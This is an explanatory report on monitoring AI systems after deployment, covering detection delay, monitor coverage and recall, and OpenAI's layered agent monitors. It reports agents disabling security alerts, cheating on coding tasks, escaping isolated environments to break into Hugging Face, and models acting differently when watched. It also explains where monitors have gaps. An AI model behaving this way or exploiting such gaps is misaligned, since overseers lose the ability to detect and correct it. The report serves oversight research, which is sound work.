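# Monitoring AI systems after deployment: detecting failures in time and protecting those who report them

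## What monitoring after deployment covers, and who controls the evidence

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and examining evidence about how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves in real use. Other industries do something similar. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which tracks the effects of medicines across the population after they reach the market. AI systems need similar attention because nobody can test in advance everything that millions of people will do with a product. The company that built a system usually holds most of the records of how it behaves, and it has a good deal to lose if those records show problems.

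### Deployment, failure and harm

Deployment means putting a system to use. A company may release the system to the public, as with a chatbot. It may supply the underlying model to another business that builds it into its own product, in which case users may not know whose model is answering them. Or it may keep the system for its own staff, which is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, separate internal deployment from development, when the system exists but is not yet in use. For monitoring, a broader definition that includes training and test runs with access to real tools is more useful, because a model with a live internet connection can do damage outside the company whether or not its makers consider it finished.

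A model that predicts sepsis illustrates the remaining terms. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often recognise it late. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the software gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a score is above the hospital's chosen threshold.

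If the score stays low for a patient who is developing sepsis, that is a failure, which means behaviour that departs from what people meant the system to do, whether or not it harms anyone. If a nurse notices the fever anyway and the patient gets antibiotics in time, the failure is a near miss, because it could have caused harm but did not. If nobody notices and the patient's kidneys fail, the hospital has an incident, and the kidney damage is the harm. A failure that crosses a boundary set for the system is also an incident, even if nobody is injured. An example is software that starts altering patient records when it only has permission to read them.

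Outside this example, definitions of "incident" vary. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counts only harm that has occurred. Most statutes define narrower categories of their own. There is also no agreed way to count incidents. For example, if one badly chosen threshold misses a hundred patients across forty hospitals, that could count as one incident or a hundred.

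A developer can report a model's accuracy honestly and still give a hospital little information about the patients the model will miss, because the result can depend on how failure is defined. Epic reported that its first sepsis model had a 76% to 83% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, a standard measure of accuracy on which guessing would get 50%. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against close to 40,000 hospital stays and got 63%. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model had learned to predict sepsis that doctors were already treating. The researchers used a definition closer to the official American ones and discarded scores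 that came after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

### Why testing before release leaves failures behind

Developers test their systems before release, sometimes at length, but they do so in controlled settings that differ from real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes these differences for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and users behave in ways that testers did not anticipate. Some models can apparently distinguish a test from ordinary use, so they may behave differently in the two.

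A change of users or setting can be enough to affect how well a system works. Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues followed it through 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own past patients. Accuracy on the measure described above ranged from 82% to 92%, broadly consistent with Epic's own figure of 83% to 86%. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. The first would have caught fewer cases if it had used the second's threshold. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The model cannot give a reliable score at that stage, and the reported accuracy excludes those patients.

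The data a system receives can also change while the system stays the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the original Epic model as COVID-19 arrived. Between the third week before each hospital system's first case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, and the remaining patients were sicker on average because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery.

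After deployment, general-purpose models are more likely than other AI systems to behave in ways that earlier tests did not cover, because their developers and customers connect them to web browsers, company databases and each other. Updates have the same effect. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems may change almost continuously, because no paying customer needs a stable version.

Monitoring after deployment also covers failures that can be too rare to appear in earlier testing. One testing method has a new model continue real past conversations from their openings, then grades the results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) notes that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. About nine in ten simulations of that size would show no such failure, but a service that then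 handled 100 million conversations would have about ten on average.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a partial solution to the problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a particular unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from how the largest of those probabilities grows as they add queries. Their forecasts could predict such behaviours for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The method can only measure a behaviour that someone has specified, so it offers little help with kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

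### What the NIST report found

Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants from companies, universities and federal agencies, and on 87 papers. They define monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in working operation, and sort it into six kinds. Transferred to the hospital, these would look roughly as follows:

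- Functionality: whether the scores still separate patients with sepsis from the rest.
- Operations: whether a score arrives every 15 minutes, on every ward.
- Human factors: whether staff understand the alerts and act on them. With the first Epic model only about 12% of alerted patients turned out to have sepsis, so nurses had some reason to stop looking.
- Security: whether anyone could tamper with the system or misuse it.
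- Compliance: whether its use follows the law and the hospital's own rules.
- Large-scale impacts: whether patients in general are better off for it.

Practitioners had no trusted standards for what to measure or how, and some did not know what should happen after a monitor found an anomaly. Checking whether a system was wrong requires knowing the right answer, which is often late, expensive or never available. Doctors, for example, can often be certain of sepsis only afterwards. Records are scattered across many machines and companies. Participants also said that incentives to report incidents are weak and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Open questions included who should do the monitoring, who can act on its findings, and how monitoring differs from an audit.

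This evidence is limited. The workshops produced notes on what practitioners found difficult, and the literature search stopped in June 2025. Rao and colleagues did not measure how often monitoring fails. Their list of what practitioners say they lack is still the broadest among the sources here, and many of the complaints are about access.

### Who can see what

No single party sees every sign of trouble, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Stein and Dunlop divide the holders of information into hosts (the developers and cloud companies that make models available), application providers, users and affected people. With outside researchers and regulators added, the usual position for a commercial model is something like this:

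| Who | What they can see | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data, internal test results, and logs of use on its own service | What happens to people afterwards; use inside customers' products, unless the customers share it |
| Business that deploys the system | Its own settings and users, and sometimes the outcomes | The model's inner workings; failures at other businesses |
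| User | Their own requests and the answers | Whether other people met the same failure |
| Affected person | The decision or the injury | Often, the fact that an AI system played any part |
| Outside researcher | Responses to their own test queries; public collections of conversations | Private logs; versions that the company keeps for itself |
| Regulator | What the law obliges companies to submit; complaints and press reports | The underlying data; systems that nobody has told it about |

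The developer's row is the strongest because it combines three sources of evidence that are much less useful apart. Logs record what the system did, the model lets an investigator run the same case again with one detail changed, and the staff know what the company changed recently and why. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to uncover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports that the strongest evidence of how a model would behave in use came from private records that only AI developers have. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, was a much weaker substitute.

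The sepsis model is an exception. The hospital had both the model's scores and the medical records, so its own researchers could compare them and publish the results. A business that buys access to a general-purpose model may also have data on outcomes, but it sees only its own small share of the model's use.

Developers still do not see everything. According to research that Rao and colleagues quote, a developer does not know how people use its model inside another company's product unless that company monitors this use and shares the information. Models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are free to download may have no central party to monitor them. Automatic monitoring is also incomplete when a company does control the system. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.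 Some reasons for keeping records private are good. Logs contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and companies often promise business customers privacy by contract.

The imbalance is greatest in internal deployment. A system that only employees use doesn't generate the complaints, press stories and outside research that a public product does, and Kwon and Casper conclude that information about it leaves the company only when the company chooses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise calls such systems the least transparent to researchers. They can also be riskier than public products, since companies often run them with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as the ability to change code or start a training run. Kwon and Casper contrast internal deployment with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. An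 AI regulator can get information only by asking for it, but needs that information to know what to ask for.

### Noticed late, or noticed and not passed on

A failure can go on doing harm because nobody notices it, or because somebody notices but the information isn't passed on. The two questions are therefore whether monitoring a system in use can detect a failure before it does harm, and whether the people and procedures that report bad news outside a company can be protected from suppression. Suppression here means any act or rule of the system's developer that prevents a true report from being made, from reaching people who could act on it, or from being published.

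Detecting failures in time and protecting those who report them depend on each other. Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act recognises it. Suppose an engineer at the developer spots a fault within an hour but isn't allowed to disclose it outside the company, and the hospital that could switch the model off hears about it a month later. The hospital's detection delay is then a month, however good the developer's monitor was. Legal protection for the engineer, in turn, achieves little if the company kept no logs and there is nothing to report.

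Publishing findings openly does not guarantee a fix either. In August 2025, about four years after the Michigan evaluation appeared, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model.

Four terms recur in debates about how such knowledge should be shared. A whistleblower is a person, usually a current or former employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who might act on it. An incident report is a written account of a particular failure and its consequences, sent by a company, user or bystander to a regulator, a database or the developer. An audit is a structured examination of a system or company against stated criteria, ideally by someone with no stake in the result. A confidentiality agreement is a contract not to disclose certain information, which can protect patient records and trade secrets but can also prevent safety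 warnings from reaching people outside the organisation.

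## What it takes to detect a failure before it does harm

Suppose a hospital updates its patient-record software at 9:00 on a Monday, and from then on temperature readings no longer reach its sepsis model. The model still produces a score every 15 minutes, but patients with a fever now look healthier than they are. What happens next might go like this:

| Step | At the hospital | Time since onset |
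|---|---|---|
| Onset | Temperature readings stop reaching the model | 0 |
| First recorded signal | The log shows a score with an empty temperature field | 15 minutes |
| Alert | A nightly check of the logs flags the empty fields | 15 hours |
| Recognition | An analyst who can switch the model off reads the flag and understands it | 25 hours |
| Containment | The hospital switches off the scores and tells the wards to rely on their own checks | 26 hours |
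| Notice to those affected | Doctors learn which patients had unreliable scores | 30 hours |

The detection delay was 25 hours, and very little of it depended on how good the monitor was. The evidence was in the log after 15 minutes, but the nightly check didn't run for almost another 15 hours, and nobody read the result for ten hours after that. A daily check adds an average of about 12 hours to the time it takes to detect a failure that starts at a random time, however accurate the check is. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the questions that practitioners have not settled.

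The steps can happen in a different order. For instance, a nurse may notice the odd scores before any alert. If an alert reaches only a technician who has no authority to switch off the model, the delay continues.

Containment means stopping a failure from continuing or spreading. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives examples for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, such as killing a process, cutting a machine off from the network and revoking access credentials. Containment does not repair damage already done. Switching off the sepsis model, for example, does not help a patient whom the ward wrongly left alone on Monday evening, so notice is a separate step.

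### The condition for prevention

Monitoring prevents a harm if the time from the start of a failure to its containment is shorter than the time the failure takes to cause that harm. Car makers follow a version of this rule under ISO 26262, their industry's functional safety standard. The time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be shorter than the time between the fault and the hazardous event it would cause (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024).

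Winn Schwartau, who introduced the same idea to computer security in 1999, writes it as P > D + R. The time a protection holds (P) must exceed the time to detect an attack (D) plus the time to respond (R). In his example, robbers hammer on a jewellery shop's window, the alarm goes off after a second and the police need two minutes to arrive. Ordinary glass would break before then, but a window that withstands three minutes of hammering would save the jewels. Defenders can therefore meet the condition by responding faster or by making the harm take longer.

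A failure can be contained in time to protect some people but not others. The hospital took 26 hours to contain the failure, and sepsis can become dangerous within a few hours. The monitoring protected a patient who arrived on Wednesday, but not one who developed sepsis on Monday afternoon.

Data from computer security suggest that defenders often detect attacks far too late to prevent harm. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, examined a public collection of data breaches and found 150 malware and hacking cases with an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average, and defenders had discovered only about a third of the attacks within 60 days. Only five cases gave an exact time for the theft of data. Four of those also had a definite discovery time, and in all four the theft came first. In one, the theft took two days and discovery took 15. Because a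 collection of breaches leaves out attacks that somebody stopped in time, these data show that long delays happen, but not how often monitoring works. The sample is also tiny, old and limited to attacks by humans.

The argument that monitoring can prevent harm needs all of the following premises:

- The failure leaves a signal in some record before it does harm.
- A monitor examines that record and flags the failure.
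- Someone able to act reads the flag and believes it.
- That person, or an automatic control, can stop the failure.
- All of this finishes before the harm happens.

A failure may give no early signal. When a software agent deletes a database, the first sign of trouble in the log may be the deletion itself. When a chatbot gives wrong advice in the same confident tone as good advice, nothing in the log marks the advice as wrong.

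How much warning people get also depends on how they have set up the system, so the same model may not give all its users the same warning. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and coded whether the user took part in each of the agent's contributions or the agent worked alone between check-ins. They found the same 12 kinds of failure in both groups. When agents worked alone, however, the incidents included irreversible actions, harm to people who had never used the agent, and lapses in supervision while the system still seemed to be working. The databases collect cases that caused harm or controversy, so they don't show how many similar failures people caught early.

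### The chance of catching a single failure

Some failures are serious enough that one catch should set off a response, such as an agent copying private files to an outside server. Let s be the coverage, the share of activity that a monitor examines, and r its recall, the share of real failures it flags among those it examines. The chance of catching any one failure is then

q = s × r.

If each failure has the same chance q of being caught, the first catch comes on average at failure number 1/q, just as the first six comes on average at the sixth roll of a die. The average number of failures missed before the first catch is one less, or (1 − q)/q.

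With coverage of 80% and recall of 50%, q is 0.4 and the monitor misses 1.5 failures on average before it catches one. With the same recall but coverage of 1%, q is 0.005 and the monitor misses 199 on average. The second monitor may use the same software as the first, but its operator runs it on only a small sample, perhaps to save money.

If a single failure does the damage, the chance of catching the first one matters, not the average number of misses before a catch. That chance is 40% for the first monitor and 0.5% for the second. How long the misses last also depends on how often failures occur. The second monitor's average of 199 misses would take about two days at 100 failures a day, but almost four years at one a week.

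The calculation assumes that catches are independent, so that missing one failure doesn't change the chance of missing the next. This is often false, because a monitor that misses one failure tends to miss similar ones. Suppose the 50% recall comes from two equally common types of failure, one that the monitor always flags and one that it never flags. With 80% coverage, it will usually catch the first type the first time it occurs, but it will miss the second type every time, so the expected number of misses is infinite.

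Less extreme differences in recall matter too. Suppose recall is 87.5% for half of the failure types and 12.5% for the rest, so that it averages 50%. With 80% coverage, monitoring would miss an average of about 0.4 failures of an easily detected type before catching one, and 9 of a hard type. Someone who doesn't know which type is coming should expect 4.7 misses, about three times the 1.5 that the average recall suggests. Developers who report only overall recall are therefore likely to make their monitoring look faster than it is.

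Coverage causes the same problem when the sample isn't random. If a company monitors its own chatbot but has promised its business customers not to read their traffic, it has zero coverage of a failure that occurs only in one customer's product. Coverage is also zero for an attacker who learns which channels the company watches and uses others, and for the failures of a model that behaves well when it detects that it is being monitored.

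### Noticing that failures have become more common

For many products, developers need to check whether the failure rate has gone up. If an assistant has always got 1% of answers wrong, another wrong answer doesn't show that anything has changed.

The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Here is how it works when a developer wants to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%:

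1. Check a case. If it is a failure, add 0.69 to a running total, because a failure is twice as likely at the higher rate and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69.
2. If it is not a failure, subtract 0.01, because a success is very slightly less likely at the higher rate.
3. If the total drops below zero, reset it to zero, so that a long good spell doesn't hide a later problem.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

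The running total drifts down and keeps returning to zero at a 1% failure rate, but drifts up at 2%. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection, as the bounds in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) confirm.

Two quantities determine roughly how long the delay will be. The mean time to false alarm is the average number of cases that the monitor would go through before it raised an alarm with nothing wrong. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how different the new situation is from the old one. More exactly, it is the average amount that each case adds to the total once the change has happened. The approximation is

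delay ≈ ln(mean time to false alarm) / Kullback-Leibler divergence.

*Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) describes the divergence as a kind of distance between the old behaviour and the new, with detection taking longer when the two are closer.

In the example, the divergence is 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102, or about 0.0039. If the developer accepts one false alarm per million cases, the delay is the natural logarithm of a million, 13.8, divided by 0.0039, or about 3,500 cases. Since an extra 1% of cases fail, about 35 more people than usual get a wrong answer before the alarm. Because the delay grows with the logarithm, reducing false alarms from one per thousand cases to one per million only doubles it.

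These are checked cases, though. If the developer checks 1% of the traffic, 350,000 people use the product in the meantime and 3,500 extra failures occur.

The checks also have to be accurate. Suppose an automatic grader catches only half of the wrong answers and marks 5% of good ones as failures. The reported failure rate then rises only from 5.45% to 5.9%, which is much harder to detect, and the formula puts the delay at about 72,000 cases. This rough formula overstates the delay because its threshold is stricter than needed to limit false alarms to one per million cases. A more precise calculation gives about 1,800 cases with perfect checks and 22,000 with the flawed grader. By either method, the flawed grader makes the delay more than ten times as long.

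Detection also takes longer when the correct outcome of a case isn't known right away. A bank may not know that it approved a fraudulent payment until the customer reads a statement and disputes it, which can take months. Suppose a service handles and checks 500 cases a day, and its monitor needs 3,500 cases to raise an alarm. If outcomes are known immediately, the alarm comes after a week, with 35 extra failures. If each outcome arrives 60 days late, the alarm comes after 67 days, with 335 extra failures. No statistical method can remove that 60-day delay. The developer could monitor something faster, such as complaints, but they are a less reliable sign of failure, so the monitor would need more of them.

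Another limitation of CUSUM is that it detects only changes from a baseline, so it will never flag a product that has had a 2% failure rate since launch. Someone also has to decide in advance what to measure. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) that a narrow measure finds the expected problem quickly but may miss others, while a broad one is slower to find any particular problem. Their alternative updates its estimate of what has changed as new data arrive, while limiting false alarms. On three real datasets, including one from software that drafts clinical notes, it detected shifts faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm level. It still needs a sample of normal behaviour for comparison.

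Textbook change detection treats cases as independent. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for using change detection on deployed language models but notes that their interactions depend on one another, since users adapt to earlier answers and the sources a model consults change. A hundred failures from one user who keeps repeating a question are much weaker evidence than a hundred from different people.

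The detectors tested in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) took much longer than the theoretical minimum to catch hallucinations, which are statements that a language model makes up. Itkin measured the delay as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model produces between the start of a made-up passage and the alarm. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum of about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector took 11.5 tokens for the hallucinations it caught, which were only 24% of the total. A slower detector took 17.9 tokens but caught 40%. Made-up passages in the data lasted about 11 tokens on average, so even the fastest alarm would often come as the passage was ending.

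Itkin traced most of the gap to how poorly the detectors' scores separated true text from false. Simply adding more signals didn't help. The numbers come from one dataset and will differ elsewhere, but anyone reading a claim about fast detection should ask what share of failures the average includes.

### False alarms and the queue for review

A flag shortens the delay only if someone reads it and believes it, and when failures are rare, most flags are false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with the standard medical example of a test that is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick.

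An AI service might handle a million conversations a day, 100 of which contain a serious failure. Its monitor might read them all, flag half of the failures, and wrongly flag 1% of the ordinary conversations. It would then produce 50 correct flags and 9,999 false ones each day, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct.

Suppose the company employs 50 reviewers, each of whom can read 100 flags a day. Together they read 5,000 of the 10,049 flags that arrive daily. After a month, about 150,000 flags are waiting, and if the reviewers take them in order, a flag raised that day will wait about a month to be read. The software still raises alerts within seconds, but the detection delay grows by about a day every day.

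The company could hire more reviewers or have the present ones read a random half of the flags. Reading half would clear the backlog but cut effective recall from 50% to 25%, raising the expected number of misses before the first catch from one to three. The company could instead add a second automatic check. If that removed 95% of the false flags and kept 80% of the real ones, reviewers would get 540 flags a day, 40 of them real. Recall would fall to 40%, but reviewers could read every flag the same day. I would accept the lower recall in most cases, provided that the second check doesn't filter out one type of failure entirely.

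When most alarms are false, reviewers also stop expecting them to mean anything, and may be slow to act on a real one even when they could do something about it. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The nurses who complained about the sepsis alerts at Michigan faced a much higher share of false alarms than that.

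### Checking before an action or after it

Once someone has recognised a failure, they still have to stop it, which software can do very quickly. *AIR* (2026) describes an incident-response system that runs while an AI agent works, and reports that the system confirms an incident in a small fraction of the agent's total running time. The measurement starts when one of the system's rules fires, so it leaves out any failure that no rule covers.

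Stopping a failure can also get harder with time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the term "cascade event" for a failure that spreads across loosely connected AI systems faster than people can oversee it. Switching off the first system may then do little to stop the failure.

One way to catch a failure in time is to check an action before it takes effect. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a company that promises to shut down a coding agent if it turns out to be secretly working against its instructions. Because harmful code could reach a product before anyone notices, the company would hold all of the agent's code until it passed a review. If a problem was discovered later, the company would trace everything the agent had contributed since the last point known to be clean, remove it from every product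 and check it again.

When an action is held until a reviewer has checked it, the harm can't begin before the check is over, so a slow check delays the action but doesn't make it less safe. Recall matters as much as before, because a reviewer who spots half of the bad actions will approve the other half. Reviewers may also get worse with practice. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people whose job was to check automated recommendations came to accept them without much scrutiny.

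Holds delay harmless actions as well as harmful ones. In the example with a million conversations, holding each flagged one for a human decision would make 9,999 people a day wait unnecessarily. It makes more sense to hold only actions that are hard to undo, which are usually a small share of what a system does, and to check the rest afterwards.

### An irreversible act

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent for office work, and the agent emails a spreadsheet with the diagnoses of 3,000 patients to an outside mailing list. The message leaves within a second. A monitor flags it after five seconds, an employee reads the flag ten minutes later, and she takes two minutes to revoke the agent's access.

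The harm was done in one second, and containment took just over 12 minutes, which is fast by most standards. A monitor that worked twice as fast would save two and a half seconds. Even a monitor with perfect recall would not have prevented this disclosure, although it could stop a second email and let the clinic warn the patients.

The clinic could instead delay the harm by holding all outgoing mail for 15 minutes. The same monitor and the same employee would then have time to stop the message if the monitor flags it, which at 50% recall would happen half of the time. Or the clinic could require a person to approve every attachment sent to an outside address. If it sends 40 of those a day, somebody can look at each one. Neither measure helps if the agent can also upload the file to a website, so the clinic has to know every way the data could leave.

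### A slow harm spread over many people

Suppose an assistant answers questions about welfare benefits in 50,000 conversations a day. After an update, it wrongly tells 2% of people that they don't qualify, up from 1%, but no single conversation looks alarming. These people lose money only if they miss the deadline to apply, which falls within 90 days after they ask.

The company sends a random 500 conversations a day to benefits experts, who take two weeks to return their verdicts. By the rough formula, it needs 3,500 verdicts, which takes a week of sampling. With the two-week wait, the alarm comes on day 21, and the company reverses the update on day 22. By then about 11,000 extra people have received the wrong answer.

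Most of the 11,000 people have not lost anything yet, so what happens to them depends on whether the company notifies them. If corrections go out on day 25 and the deadlines are spread evenly, about 1,700 people have already missed theirs. The other 9,300 or so can still apply if the message reaches them and they act on it. If the company reverses the update but tells nobody, nearly all of the 11,000 may miss their deadlines, even though it contained the failure before most of the harm occurred. Notifying them is also hard, because the company knows that the error rate went up but not which of the 1.1 million conversations were wrong, so it has to re-check them or write to everyone.

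Having an expert approve each answer before it is sent would mean running the service by hand. The company could instead release the update at first to 2% of users, who account for 1,000 conversations a day. If it takes its daily sample of 500 from that group, the alarm still comes on day 21, but only about 220 extra people get the wrong answer before the company reverses the update.

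## How failures are noticed in systems already in use

A monitor can recognise a failure only from the evidence it receives. An empty temperature field is easy to find in a log, but someone had to read the benefits assistant's answers to know that they were wrong. Developers and their customers use six main methods, often several at once:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How fast it works |
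|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | The user's request, the answer or both | A score that can block the answer or send it for closer checking | Before the user sees the answer, or soon afterwards |
| Models that watch agents | An agent's actions and often its written reasoning | A flag, sometimes followed by an automatic investigation | Minutes to hours after the action |
| Pattern analysis that staff can't read | Many related requests from one customer | A short signal naming the type of activity | Once enough related requests exist |
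| Human review of a sample | A small share of conversations, picked at random | A verdict on each and an estimated failure rate | Days or weeks |
| User complaints | Whatever somebody noticed and chose to report | A description of one case | Minutes to years |
| Drift checks on predictive models | Inputs and scores, plus outcomes if anyone knows them | A warning that something has changed | Days without outcomes, often months with them |

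### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as harmless requests and requests for help with a weapon. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which fast classifiers screen requests and answers while the user waits, and slower, more expensive ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged. The accumulated logs are also checked periodically for problems that the fast classifiers may be unable to detect.

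Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind have both described monitoring systems that begin with a probe. A probe checks the numbers that a model computes internally while processing a request, looking for patterns that tend to accompany harmful requests. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation, and a language model needs to read only the text that the probe flags. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, Anthropic's system examines each request together with its answer and looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's examines only the request and looks for help with cyberattacks.

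A classifier that reads only requests can act before the model has written anything, but it can't detect a dangerous answer to an ordinary question. Reading the answer as well helps only with the kinds of failure the classifier has learned to detect. A classifier trained on weapons questions will probably let through an answer that tells a diabetic to stop taking insulin.

Both companies built these systems to catch misuse by people, and neither system checks for a model misbehaving on its own. Anthropic's strong results also came from testers who were trying to get past its classifier, so they are little help in estimating how many ordinary mistakes a classifier would catch.

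### Models that watch agents

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one session, and a failure may be clear only to someone who knows what the user asked for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case inside the company in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because it thought the instruction covered those too. Someone who saw only the command to switch off alerts might think it was legitimate.

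Developers have a second model read the record of an agent's work, including the commands it ran, the results and often its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the chain of thought was very useful because models about to cheat on a coding task often stated the plan openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack", which another language model could detect.

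SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that by March 2026, OpenAI had run a monitor of this kind for five months on its own employees' use of coding agents. The monitor covered tens of millions of agent sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing for misbehaviour, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately.

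These figures don't measure the monitor's recall. Employees report only what they happen to notice, so a monitor could flag every case they report and still miss everything subtle. The absence of top-level alerts is encouraging, but if three cases had warranted one, a monitor with 50% recall would still have had a one in eight chance of missing all three.

OpenAI expanded the system after July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Its monitors for misbehaving models had not been running on those tests. The new version, which the company set out in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), has four layers. A Spanish-language news report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, describes them roughly as follows:

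1. Probes scan the agent's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of more false alarms.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reads the whole history and can run code in an isolated environment to work out what happened.
4. For sensitive work, a further automatic investigation compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

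The reviewing model also gets a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, because OpenAI is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes always miss a certain kind, the reviewing model will get one case in 20, so on average 19 cases will go unreviewed before the first one reaches it.

The random sample also helps the company estimate how much its probes miss. Suppose the probes flag nothing in a million sessions, and the reviewing model finds five real failures among the 50,000 it samples from them. The whole million then probably contains about 100. If the probes correctly flagged 300 failures in other sessions, their recall is around 75%. The estimate is rough, since five is a small number and the reviewing model will have missed some failures too.

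NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that the training of OpenAI's most advanced models and all employee use of its coding agent, Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. The reviewing model reads the record whenever the agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Until then, if an agent works for three hours before doing either, the reviewing model may not read the record until the three hours are over.

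#### How quickly people see the alerts

The most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI. In September 2026, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. I put less weight on the replay than on the September case, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitors, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

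These times also depend on someone being available. Only alerts from the training of the most advanced models can notify an employee at any hour. For most other work, the system notifies people only during working hours, and it doesn't send these notifications for employees' use of Codex. An alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could therefore wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI says false alarms would make round-the-clock notifications for everything unmanageable. It is developing a safeguard that pauses an agent's work if nobody has dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

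#### Coverage and accuracy

In October 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 had been eligible for monitoring before the expansion, CNA reported. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that monitoring now covered all internal deployments that use tools and most other uses of the company's frontier models.

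OpenAI has tested the new system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but it gave no detection rates, according to Diario TI. It found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. Part of the advantage came from instructions OpenAI had tuned for Sol.

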